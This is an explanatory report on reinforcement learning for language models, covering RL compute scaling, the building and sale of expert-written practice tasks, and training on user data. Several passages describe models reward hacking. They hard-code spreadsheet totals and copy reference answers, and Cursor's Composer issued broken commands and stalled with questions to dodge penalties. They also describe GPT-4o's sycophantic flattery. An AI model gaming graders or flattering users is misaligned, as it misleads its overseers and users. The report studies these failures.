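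Coding tasks also need ordinary processors to run the software the model is working on. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers with browsers in each cluster. Ordinary processors are much easier to buy than AI chips, but someone has to make them work together.

### How quickly RL compute has grown

RL began as a small addition to pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. Khatri and colleagues, citing a later paper by DeepSeek, give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because the first is an outside estimate and the second covers a different model. Under either figure, RL could grow a lot before it matched the scale of pretraining.

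OpenAI used that room quickly. A chart it showed at the launch of o3 indicates that o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI reasoned that if developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs used in total, perhaps within a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI warned that developers might run short of suitable problems first, and that the experiments needed to find a training method that works could take far more compute than the final run.

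Some developers seem to have reached that point about when Epoch AI expected. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute was roughly equal to its pretraining compute. Cursor says that Composer 1.5 "scaled reinforcement learning by over 20x" compared with its first Composer model. The marketing agency Digital Applied reported in February 2026 that post-training for Composer 1.5 had taken more compute than pretraining its base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's extra pretraining and RL combined. The last two claims are second-hand, and they concern a company that makes only coding models, while code is unusually easy to check. By contrast, the K2 Team still spent most of its compute on pretraining.

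### What more RL compute buys

The largest open study of the question is the one by Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, chiefly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems under different recipes. They found that the share of unseen problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)ᴮ).

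Here *C* is RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times *C*ₘ, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that only to 99%.

A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run correctly predicted the second half. The performance ceiling depended heavily on the training recipe. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and longer rollouts and larger batches raised it in others. Many popular tricks changed only how fast the model reached its ceiling. A developer with less compute can therefore make up some of the difference through better engineering, and anyone can use the recipe that Khatri and colleagues published.

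This ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, so it is not a general limit on RL. In this study, extra compute meant more passes over the same roughly 53,000 problems. New and harder problems or a better starting model might have raised the ceiling.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports steady gains proportional to the logarithm of RL steps, but not the compute per step. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two runs, then nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on maths stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve had predicted. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight.

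The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a more pessimistic estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* in November 2025. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a maths competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 showed about the same RL slope.

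On this view, scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because RL started so small. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. Once RL also takes 100, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from RL would require large increases in total compute. Progress would then have to come mainly from having models generate longer reasoning, which costs money with every use.

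Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argued in reply that the data are too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had read the slopes off a few points on company charts, and they depend on the algorithm. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and developers have probably become more efficient since. On the cost of long answers, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December 2025 another model needed 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the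 cost.

Epoch AI has the stronger argument about how far to trust the number. Models have also improved a great deal since Ord wrote, although we can't tell from this how much is due to RL rather than better pretraining or longer answers. But Ord's point about the crossover is simple arithmetic, and better algorithms only reduce the effect he describes. While RL was cheap, a developer with modest means could multiply its RL compute by a hundred with little effect on its total spending. Once RL takes half the budget, only developers who can buy many more chips can keep multiplying it.

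Weak scaling also favours developers with fewer chips. On Ord's figures, ten times more RL compute is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. A developer with a tenth of its rival's RL compute could then match the rival's scores by using three times as many tokens per answer. This works only for tasks its model can solve at all, and Epoch AI notes that RL lets models solve some tasks that no amount of extra thinking would.

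### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL enables models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. The usual test compares pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with pass@*k*, the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL raises pass@1, but that the same model before RL does as well or better when *k* is large. They concluded that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

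For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 15.5%, but in 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@1,024 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

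Several replies followed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small model solved a wider range of problems after they trained it with RL for much longer than usual. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that the test is flawed because a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning, and that the comparison can change when the reasoning must also be correct.

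Cheng and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Their findings mostly matched those of Yue and colleagues, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that their Qwen model rarely solved before RL, training on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

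They also compared the approaches the Qwen model took to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL took an approach that had not appeared in the 16 answers before it. Some of these approaches may not have been new to the model, because an approach that a model takes 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare approaches more common.

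Chess makes it easier to see what RL changes, because there are few legal moves and researchers can estimate a model's probability for each. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved for the larger models.

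Company results are more favorable. Cursor reports that Composer 2 improved both on average and in its best of several attempts, and Meta reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@16 for Muse Spark. These results may reflect better or more varied tasks. But gains are much easier to show with 16 attempts than with 1,024, and Meta measured both rates on its training problems.

The difference between a new ability and a very rare one may not matter to somebody using the model. A coding agent that finds the right repair once in 5,000 attempts is useless if its owner has to read all 5,000. The difference matters more when deciding how to spend compute. Shen and colleagues write that developers should put more into pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and more into RL if it discovers new solutions. In the first case, a country whose developers cannot pretrain or obtain a strong model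 will soon hit a limit, however many practice tasks they have. In the second, RL compute and good tasks could get them past that limit.

In the chess experiments, splitting compute between pretraining and RL worked best. With a small total budget, most of the compute was best spent on pretraining, and RL from a weak starting model gained little. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Those percentages may not hold for frontier models, but the trend plausibly does, in which case pretraining compute remains valuable even if RL can discover new solutions.

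Cursor's plans also support this. It had reached near-frontier coding scores by applying RL to somebody else's model, and it described itself as "bottlenecked by compute". It is now using SpaceX's chips to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

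## Human experts and the building of practice tasks

Besides compute, reinforcement learning needs good tasks and graders. Programmers had already made much of this material for coding, because they write tests for their own software. Accountants, lawyers and doctors don't write such tests, so somebody has to build tasks for their fields from scratch.

### From ranking answers to writing tasks

For a long time, data companies mainly sold labels for pictures and text, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's new data firms. Chatbots also created work for people who could write good answers for a model to imitate, or rank a model's answers from better to worse. The industry has since added RL environments, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of one of the largest American vendors.

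Ranking model outputs takes a person's time for every judgement. Writing a task with an automatic grader may take days, but the grader can then score thousands of rollouts without further human work. Any mistake in the grader will also be repeated thousands of times, so care matters more than speed when writing one.

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, software engineers build the environment, while people from the relevant profession think up the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. The grader may be a strict check or a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer must cover. A model can apply the rubric, but people still write most rubrics.

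Building practice tasks takes a lot of expert time. Dagher reports that the San Francisco vendor Mercor had 256 professionals work five to ten days each to build one set of simulated companies. That is 1,280 to 2,560 days in total, or roughly five to ten years of one person's work.

### A spreadsheet task from brief to grader

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, some at companies that build environments and some at companies that train models in them. One of their examples is a copy of Excel. The model has to turn a raw file of sales into a pivot table, a summary that groups and totals the rows, showing revenue by region. A team might make such a task as follows:

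1. Engineers build a working copy of the spreadsheet program that returns to the same starting state before every attempt.
2. An accountant writes the brief and prepares the sales file. Real files contain refunds, duplicate rows and regions spelled in two ways, so the brief has to make clear how to treat them.
3. The accountant does the job and saves the result as the reference answer.
4. An engineer writes a grader that compares the model's table with the reference.
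5. A second accountant does the job without seeing the reference. If the two results differ, the brief is probably unclear or the reference wrong.
6. A model attempts the task 64 times or so. Someone reads the attempts that passed, to see whether the model really did the work, and some that failed, to see whether the grader rejected good work.
7. The team repairs whatever went wrong and tests the task again.

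The last step can take many rounds, mostly because of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Suppose the grader checks only that the right totals appear on a sheet called "Summary". The model can then calculate the totals with a short script and type them in as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as anyone adds a sale. If the engineers left the reference answer in a folder the model can open, the model can copy it. In coding tasks, models have searched for a published solution or opened a later version of the software with the fault already fixed.

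RL then reinforces the trick. Suppose two of the 64 attempts build a proper pivot table, six type in the totals, and the grader passes only those eight. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so under GRPO each of the eight gets the same advantage, about +2.6. Three quarters of the successes the model learns from are typed-in totals, and more training compute makes them more common. A better grader would change some of the sales figures, refresh the table and check that the totals update.

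Graders can also be too strict. If this one requires the regions in alphabetical order but the brief never mentioned order, training will push the model away from good work. Such faults survive even careful checking. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs that human reviewers had screened. Huxiu reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had substantive faults.

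Difficulty is another common problem. Several of the people interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never succeeds, nobody can tell whether a task is very hard or impossible unless a second expert has solved it. Buyers also want a range of difficulty. A task that the model never solves today may become useful after training on easier ones. One researcher suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

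The copied software can also have bugs. One researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have a model write the copy and barely check it. If a copy of Excel leaves out the last row of every pivot table, a model trained on it will either fail or learn a workaround that is wrong in the real program.

### What tasks cost

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, though a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. When vendors sell the copied software separately, it adds about $20,000 for a simple website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a product such as the office messaging service Slack. Two founders independently said that exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

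Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. For 100,000 tasks, the sums are:

| | Cheapest tasks | Most expensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, at $200 or $2,000 each | $20 million | $200 million |
| Compute, at $2,400 per task | $240 million | $240 million |
| Tasks as a share of the total | 8% | 45% |

The table excludes the cost of the copied software. If each copy supports 300 tasks, 100,000 tasks need about 333 copies, which would add $7 million to $100 million. At the top of both ranges, people and software cost more than compute.

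Actual budgets are probably nearer the low end. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026. These are different companies, and the compute figure covers much more than RL, but Barber and Denain are surely right that compute is a much larger expense.

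Tasks can still be a binding constraint when they take a small share of the budget, because that share does not show what a little more of an input would add. Imagine a developer with $240 million of compute, enough for 100,000 tasks. Its vendors can deliver only 40,000 that pass quality control, at $500 each. The developer spends $20 million on tasks, about 8% of its total spending, and has $144 million of compute left with no good tasks to use it on. It can train longer on the tasks it has, but the gains from that flatten out, as Khatri and colleagues found. One more good task at $500 would let the developer make good use of another $2,400 of compute, while one more chip would add very little.

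Normally a shortage like this raises prices until supply catches up. Supply may be slow to catch up here, because the shortage is mainly of people who can manage the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do their work for them. Another founder's company could have earned more if it had been able to make tasks faster at the required quality. Many of these people sell environments or build them for a living, which gives them a reason to describe their own work as the bottleneck. Still, the arithmetic supports them on quality:

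cost per usable task = (price + compute) ÷ share of tasks that work.

If half of the $200 tasks are faulty, each usable one costs ($200 + $2,400) ÷ 0.5, or $5,200. If only 5% of the $2,000 tasks are faulty, each usable one costs $4,400 ÷ 0.95, or about $4,630. The failure rates are invented, but the example shows why a developer might pay ten times as much for a task. The formula also leaves out any harm from faulty tasks beyond wasted compute, so it understates the cost of tasks that teach reward hacking.

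### The American vendors

Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to an industry count that Dagher cites. The largest vendors grew out of recruiting and labelling. Mercor began as a hiring tool. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of large models, according to a leaked financial document that Qiezi (2026) describes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds environments, as Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

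Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment startups, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic is often the first customer, and Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen of these companies, probably hoping that competition will lower prices. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team of experts.

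The experts are less concentrated in the United States than the vendors are. Mercor claims a network of more than five million experts, and vendors hire contractors in dozens of countries. But the United States has a group of companies that know how to organise these people and have learned from years of orders from the strongest developers. Dagher thinks this know-how is hard to replace. The newsletter Interconnect disagrees, arguing that data work has low margins and low barriers to entry, so Chinese companies will meet Chinese demand.

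The interviews partly support each view. If experts are easy to find, a new company can start quickly, and some have. AfterQuery, an American vendor, went from a valuation of $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to Silicon Valley 101's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026). Growth like this suggests that at least some new companies can enter the market. But AfterQuery could sell to the leading American developers, whose researchers know what their models still cannot do. Good task writers also tend to be heavy users of frontier models, and leading American developers do not officially offer their models in China.

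Finished tasks are easier to copy than know-how because they are files. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor and reportedly offered it for $1 million. That was less than one day's pay for the contractors behind the data, which Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, puts at more than $1.5 million at the time. Kannegieter also cautions that outsiders do not know how much of the stolen material was training data rather than personal records and source code.

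### China's labelling bases and new suppliers

China has a large, state-supported labelling industry. *The Human Cost of DeepSeek* (Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada, 2025) describes how local governments in smaller cities offer tax breaks to companies that employ low-wage labellers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) reports that the support also includes cheap loans and office space. In Sixth Tone, a researcher who studies the workers describes labelling centres in settlements that the government built to move villagers out of poverty. People there sort and tag images, audio and text against a timer, but their work does little to help a developer who needs an accountant to write a grader.

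Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Dagher quotes this as evidence of a lasting weakness. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes, gives a milder account in which China does have data companies, but their quality is poor, so the labs prefer to build environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba have internal teams for this. At other labs, it takes up much of the researchers' own time.

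Lambert's observation is already somewhat dated. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in annotation, including for RL. Alibaba and ByteDance now run platforms that recruit teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The platforms pay 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours. This is what workers receive, so it is not directly comparable to the $200 to $2,000 that American vendors charge.

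Investors have moved quickly too. UniPat, a company less than a year old whose founder had worked on Alibaba's models, was reportedly raising about $300 million in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as lead investor. Huxiu names Humanlaya and Copula Lab among its rivals. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company that reached that valuation with just $30 million in orders. Among the buyers, ByteDance made AI data a top-level department in August and now buys much more of it from outside, and Tencent put its chief AI scientist in charge of data in September, as Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports.

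Heavy spending has not yet made training data reliable. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving the people at the bottom with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Some suppliers label the first 5% of a batch carefully and pad out the other 95%. Large buyers have responded with ablation tests, in which they train a model with and without one supplier's data and compare the results. They permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. These tests are expensive because each one uses compute, but they should weed out the worst suppliers.

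Chinese prices are not obviously lower for the most demanding work. A complete step-by-step record of a complex job done across several tools can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. China seems to have the experts, investors and demanding customers, but to lack people with experience of running such projects. Other industries have gained such experience within a few years, but this one may not.

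### What Chinese developers buy from American vendors

Meanwhile, Chinese developers buy training data from US vendors. An August 2026 Forbes report put the spending of the six largest labs at about $500 million a year. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs in the industry gave Forbes the number and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter account of the Forbes story, describes the executives' figures as estimates of market size. The number is therefore a second-hand estimate from people who benefit if the market looks large. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for RL environments.

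Sales by two other vendors allow a rough check of the $500 million figure. Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. That is about $25 million a year based on its average revenue for the half-year, or $40 million based on its faster pace in June. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Together that is less than a fifth of $500 million. The rest would have to come from Surge and other vendors, which have not published their Chinese sales.

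Z Finance also puts China's whole core budget for high-end data at roughly 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or $150 million to $300 million. That is less than the $500 million Forbes gives for American vendors alone. The larger figure could include simpler labelling, so it is not a reliable estimate of what Chinese labs spend on expert-built tasks.

The evidence that the trade exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs, but noted that the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied. It had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. According to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent wanted to buy environments for finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, though ChinaTalk did not establish that vendors had sold any for cybersecurity or biology.

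Many of these purchases are ready-made datasets that vendors sell to several customers, which makes them cheaper. The datasets also reflect some of what vendors learned on earlier projects. A vendor that spent months working out how to grade a financial model for an American lab can use the same methods in a standard product, so the Chinese buyer skips much of the trial and error.

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. They believe its environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Their SemiAnalysis report gives no contract or experiment to support this judgement. Dagher repeats it but omits "we think" and "we believe", which makes it sound more certain than it is.

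The company Mercor had specialists write 1,928 tasks and used them to train a large open-weight Qwen model. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost about $400,000 to $3.9 million, which is little for a gain of 11 points. But Mercor was advertising its own product, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other work.

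So expert-built tasks pass some of the tests for a national asset, but they are still not hard for Chinese developers to buy. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers. According to Kulikova, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Scale AI turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, and its founder and the founder of Micro1 have since criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive rejects the charge that the company helps Chinese customers copy American models. If Washington stopped the sales, as Dagher wants, Chinese developers could still buy from the Australian company Appen, which already supplies them, and vendors in India could probably supply more.

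### Whether models can build the tasks

All of this could matter less if models learn to build the tasks themselves, and they already do much of the building for code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started from 450,000 proposed changes to public software. A language model worked out how to install each program, and separate software ran its tests. The project kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, or about one for every twenty proposed changes. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from the same software by having a model insert new faults. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to train its V3.2 model. At $200 per task, experts would have charged almost $5 million for that many.

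These methods rely on tests that human programmers wrote for other reasons. Office work is harder to automate because no such tests exist. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, tried to solve this by assembling environments from reusable parts: the purpose of a task, its rules, its data and the software it runs on. When an environment fails, because an application lacks a tool the task requires, for example, their system repairs the part, which also improves every other environment that uses it. They built 5,465 environments across 223 applications. One round of repairs raised the share of environments with a solvable task from 71.6% to 88.3%.

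Training on these environments also worked. On AutomationBench, supervised fine-tuning raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 16.0% to 32.0%. A newer Qwen model of the same size, which started at 37.6%, gained only 2.7 points from RL. These results may suggest that automatically built tasks help a weak model more than a strong one. If so, a developer that is behind could use them to catch up, while the leader would still need experts for the hardest tasks. The results do not show that supervised fine-tuning works better than RL, because the two models differ. About one environment in nine was still unsolvable after the repairs, and even a solvable task can have a grader that the model can fool.

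Other work from 2026 automates different parts of the job:

- *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) avoids specialised environments altogether. It describes RL on general tasks inside an ordinary simulated computer, without data made specially for agents.
- *RLAnything* (2026) presents a system that adjusts the difficulty of tasks during training and improves the model that scores them at the same time. It reports gains in computer use, text games and coding.
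- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, had a model study its own failures and propose changes to its next round of training. After some RL, the model did this better than the original base model had. They tested the idea in a simple game on a grid, which is much easier to redesign than an office.
- *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a layer of software that changes how an existing environment behaves, which gives the model new situations to practise in. Agents trained this way scored up to 9 points higher on new tasks.

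EnvHarness keeps the grader that people built for the original environment and presents this as an advantage because that grader is trusted. This seems to reflect what automation can currently do. Models can produce software, data and task variations in large quantities. Deciding what counts as a good tax return is harder for them, because a model that misunderstands tax law will build that misunderstanding into the grader.

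Unless Mercor spent far more than it earned in the first half of 2026, it paid the experts who make its tasks well over twice as much as it paid for tokens. Its accounts are sometimes cited as a sign that models are taking over. Its chief executive says that the company spends more on tokens than on employees, and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* puts the ratio at three to one. But the experts are mostly contractors, whose pay is a separate cost. Qiezi reports that contractors receive about two thirds of the company's revenue. In the first half of 2026, their share would have been around $410 million, leaving about $205 million for everything else. Even if salaries and tokens used up all of that, tokens at three times the cost of salaries would come to roughly $150 million.

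Even so, $150 million of compute in six months would be a lot for a company that does not train frontier models. Dagher argues that China would have to use scarce computing power, as well as labour, to replace what it now buys from American vendors. The amount of computing power needed will probably grow as models do more of the building.

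## User behaviour data and data from the physical world

Practice tasks imitate work that people do, but a company with a popular product can also record the work itself. AI developers train on such records, and most of the uses they have found depend more on a good signal than on a huge number of users. Having the most users is therefore less of an advantage than the older view of data implies.

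### How user data enters training

A user who picks the better of two answers, or clicks thumbs-up, gives the developer a judgement. Nobody can judge every rollout this way, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. If it gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), training adjusts it until

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

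fits the recorded choices as well as possible. An answer that scores two points more than its rival should win about 88% of the time. RL then uses the reward model as a grader. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, calls preferences "a crude signal", because a model may learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point instead of learning to check its facts.

Edits are more informative. If a programmer accepts a suggested change and it is still in the code a day later, the AI developer can turn that behaviour directly into a score, without asking the programmer for a rating.

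User requests are a good source of realistic tasks because they show what people want done. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor can build training tasks from user data. For Composer 2, Cursor matched its mix of RL tasks to the most common uses of its product and made the environments resemble real sessions. The tasks in Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, also come from real sessions, and they have shorter descriptions and need larger code changes than those in public benchmarks. The median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. In one task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded. The model has to work out from the code and some misleading logs that the fault is in a separate tool that converts the program into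 an older form of the language. Cursor took the benchmark's tasks from its own engineers' sessions, so a company with no customers could collect similar ones.

A developer's staff can work out what to train next by reading conversations that ended badly and looking for a common cause. They can then commission tasks that exercise the weakness. This takes few records, because someone who reads 200 randomly chosen failures has a 95% chance of seeing a given fault that accounts for 1.5% of them.

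### Cursor's training on live use

The best documented case of training on user behaviour is Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). All the results below come from the company.

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

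0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. If users had accepted 25 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Programmers surely noticed the difference, but most of what the model learned was when not to make a suggestion, rather than how to write better code.

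In March 2026 the company described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that simulated environments work very well for code, but that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live training gets round the problem with real people:

1. Cursor serves the current model, and software in the editor records how users respond.
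2. Other programs turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, in case it has got worse at something.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of RL works best on a model's own recent behaviour, and week-old records might contain outputs that the current version would no longer produce.

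Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a commercial product but small. Cursor's extra pretraining and its RL on simulated tasks added about 25 points to Kimi K2.5's score on CursorBench. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but data from live use seems to refine a model's abilities rather than be their main source.

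The model also found ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain. That is true of broken commands, but less obviously true of faults that users like.

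Cursor's largest use of its records came after it began working with SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and agents work with code and software tools. That is a large amount, given that the largest K2-Horizon model, from Abu Dhabi, used about 15 trillion tokens for all its pretraining. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, claimed the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest.

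The scores of Grok 4.7, a later model from the same partnership, are not what one would expect if Cursor's records had given SpaceX something its rivals lacked, because the model does not stand out at programming. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published in September, gives it 46.3% on CursorBench, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. On long tasks at a command line, it scored 38.0% to Fable 5.1's 57.9%. It beat both rivals in electrical engineering and legal work, subjects on which programmers' sessions contain very little. This comparison can't settle the matter, because the models differ in too many other ways and Anthropic has a popular coding tool of its own.

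### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had one of the world's largest chatbot audiences when it made its best-known mistake with user feedback. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, and that the update it examines added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

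An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from predicted clicks, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up a fifth of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If clicks make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The change in weighting alone makes RL push the model towards flattery in every conversation of this kind.

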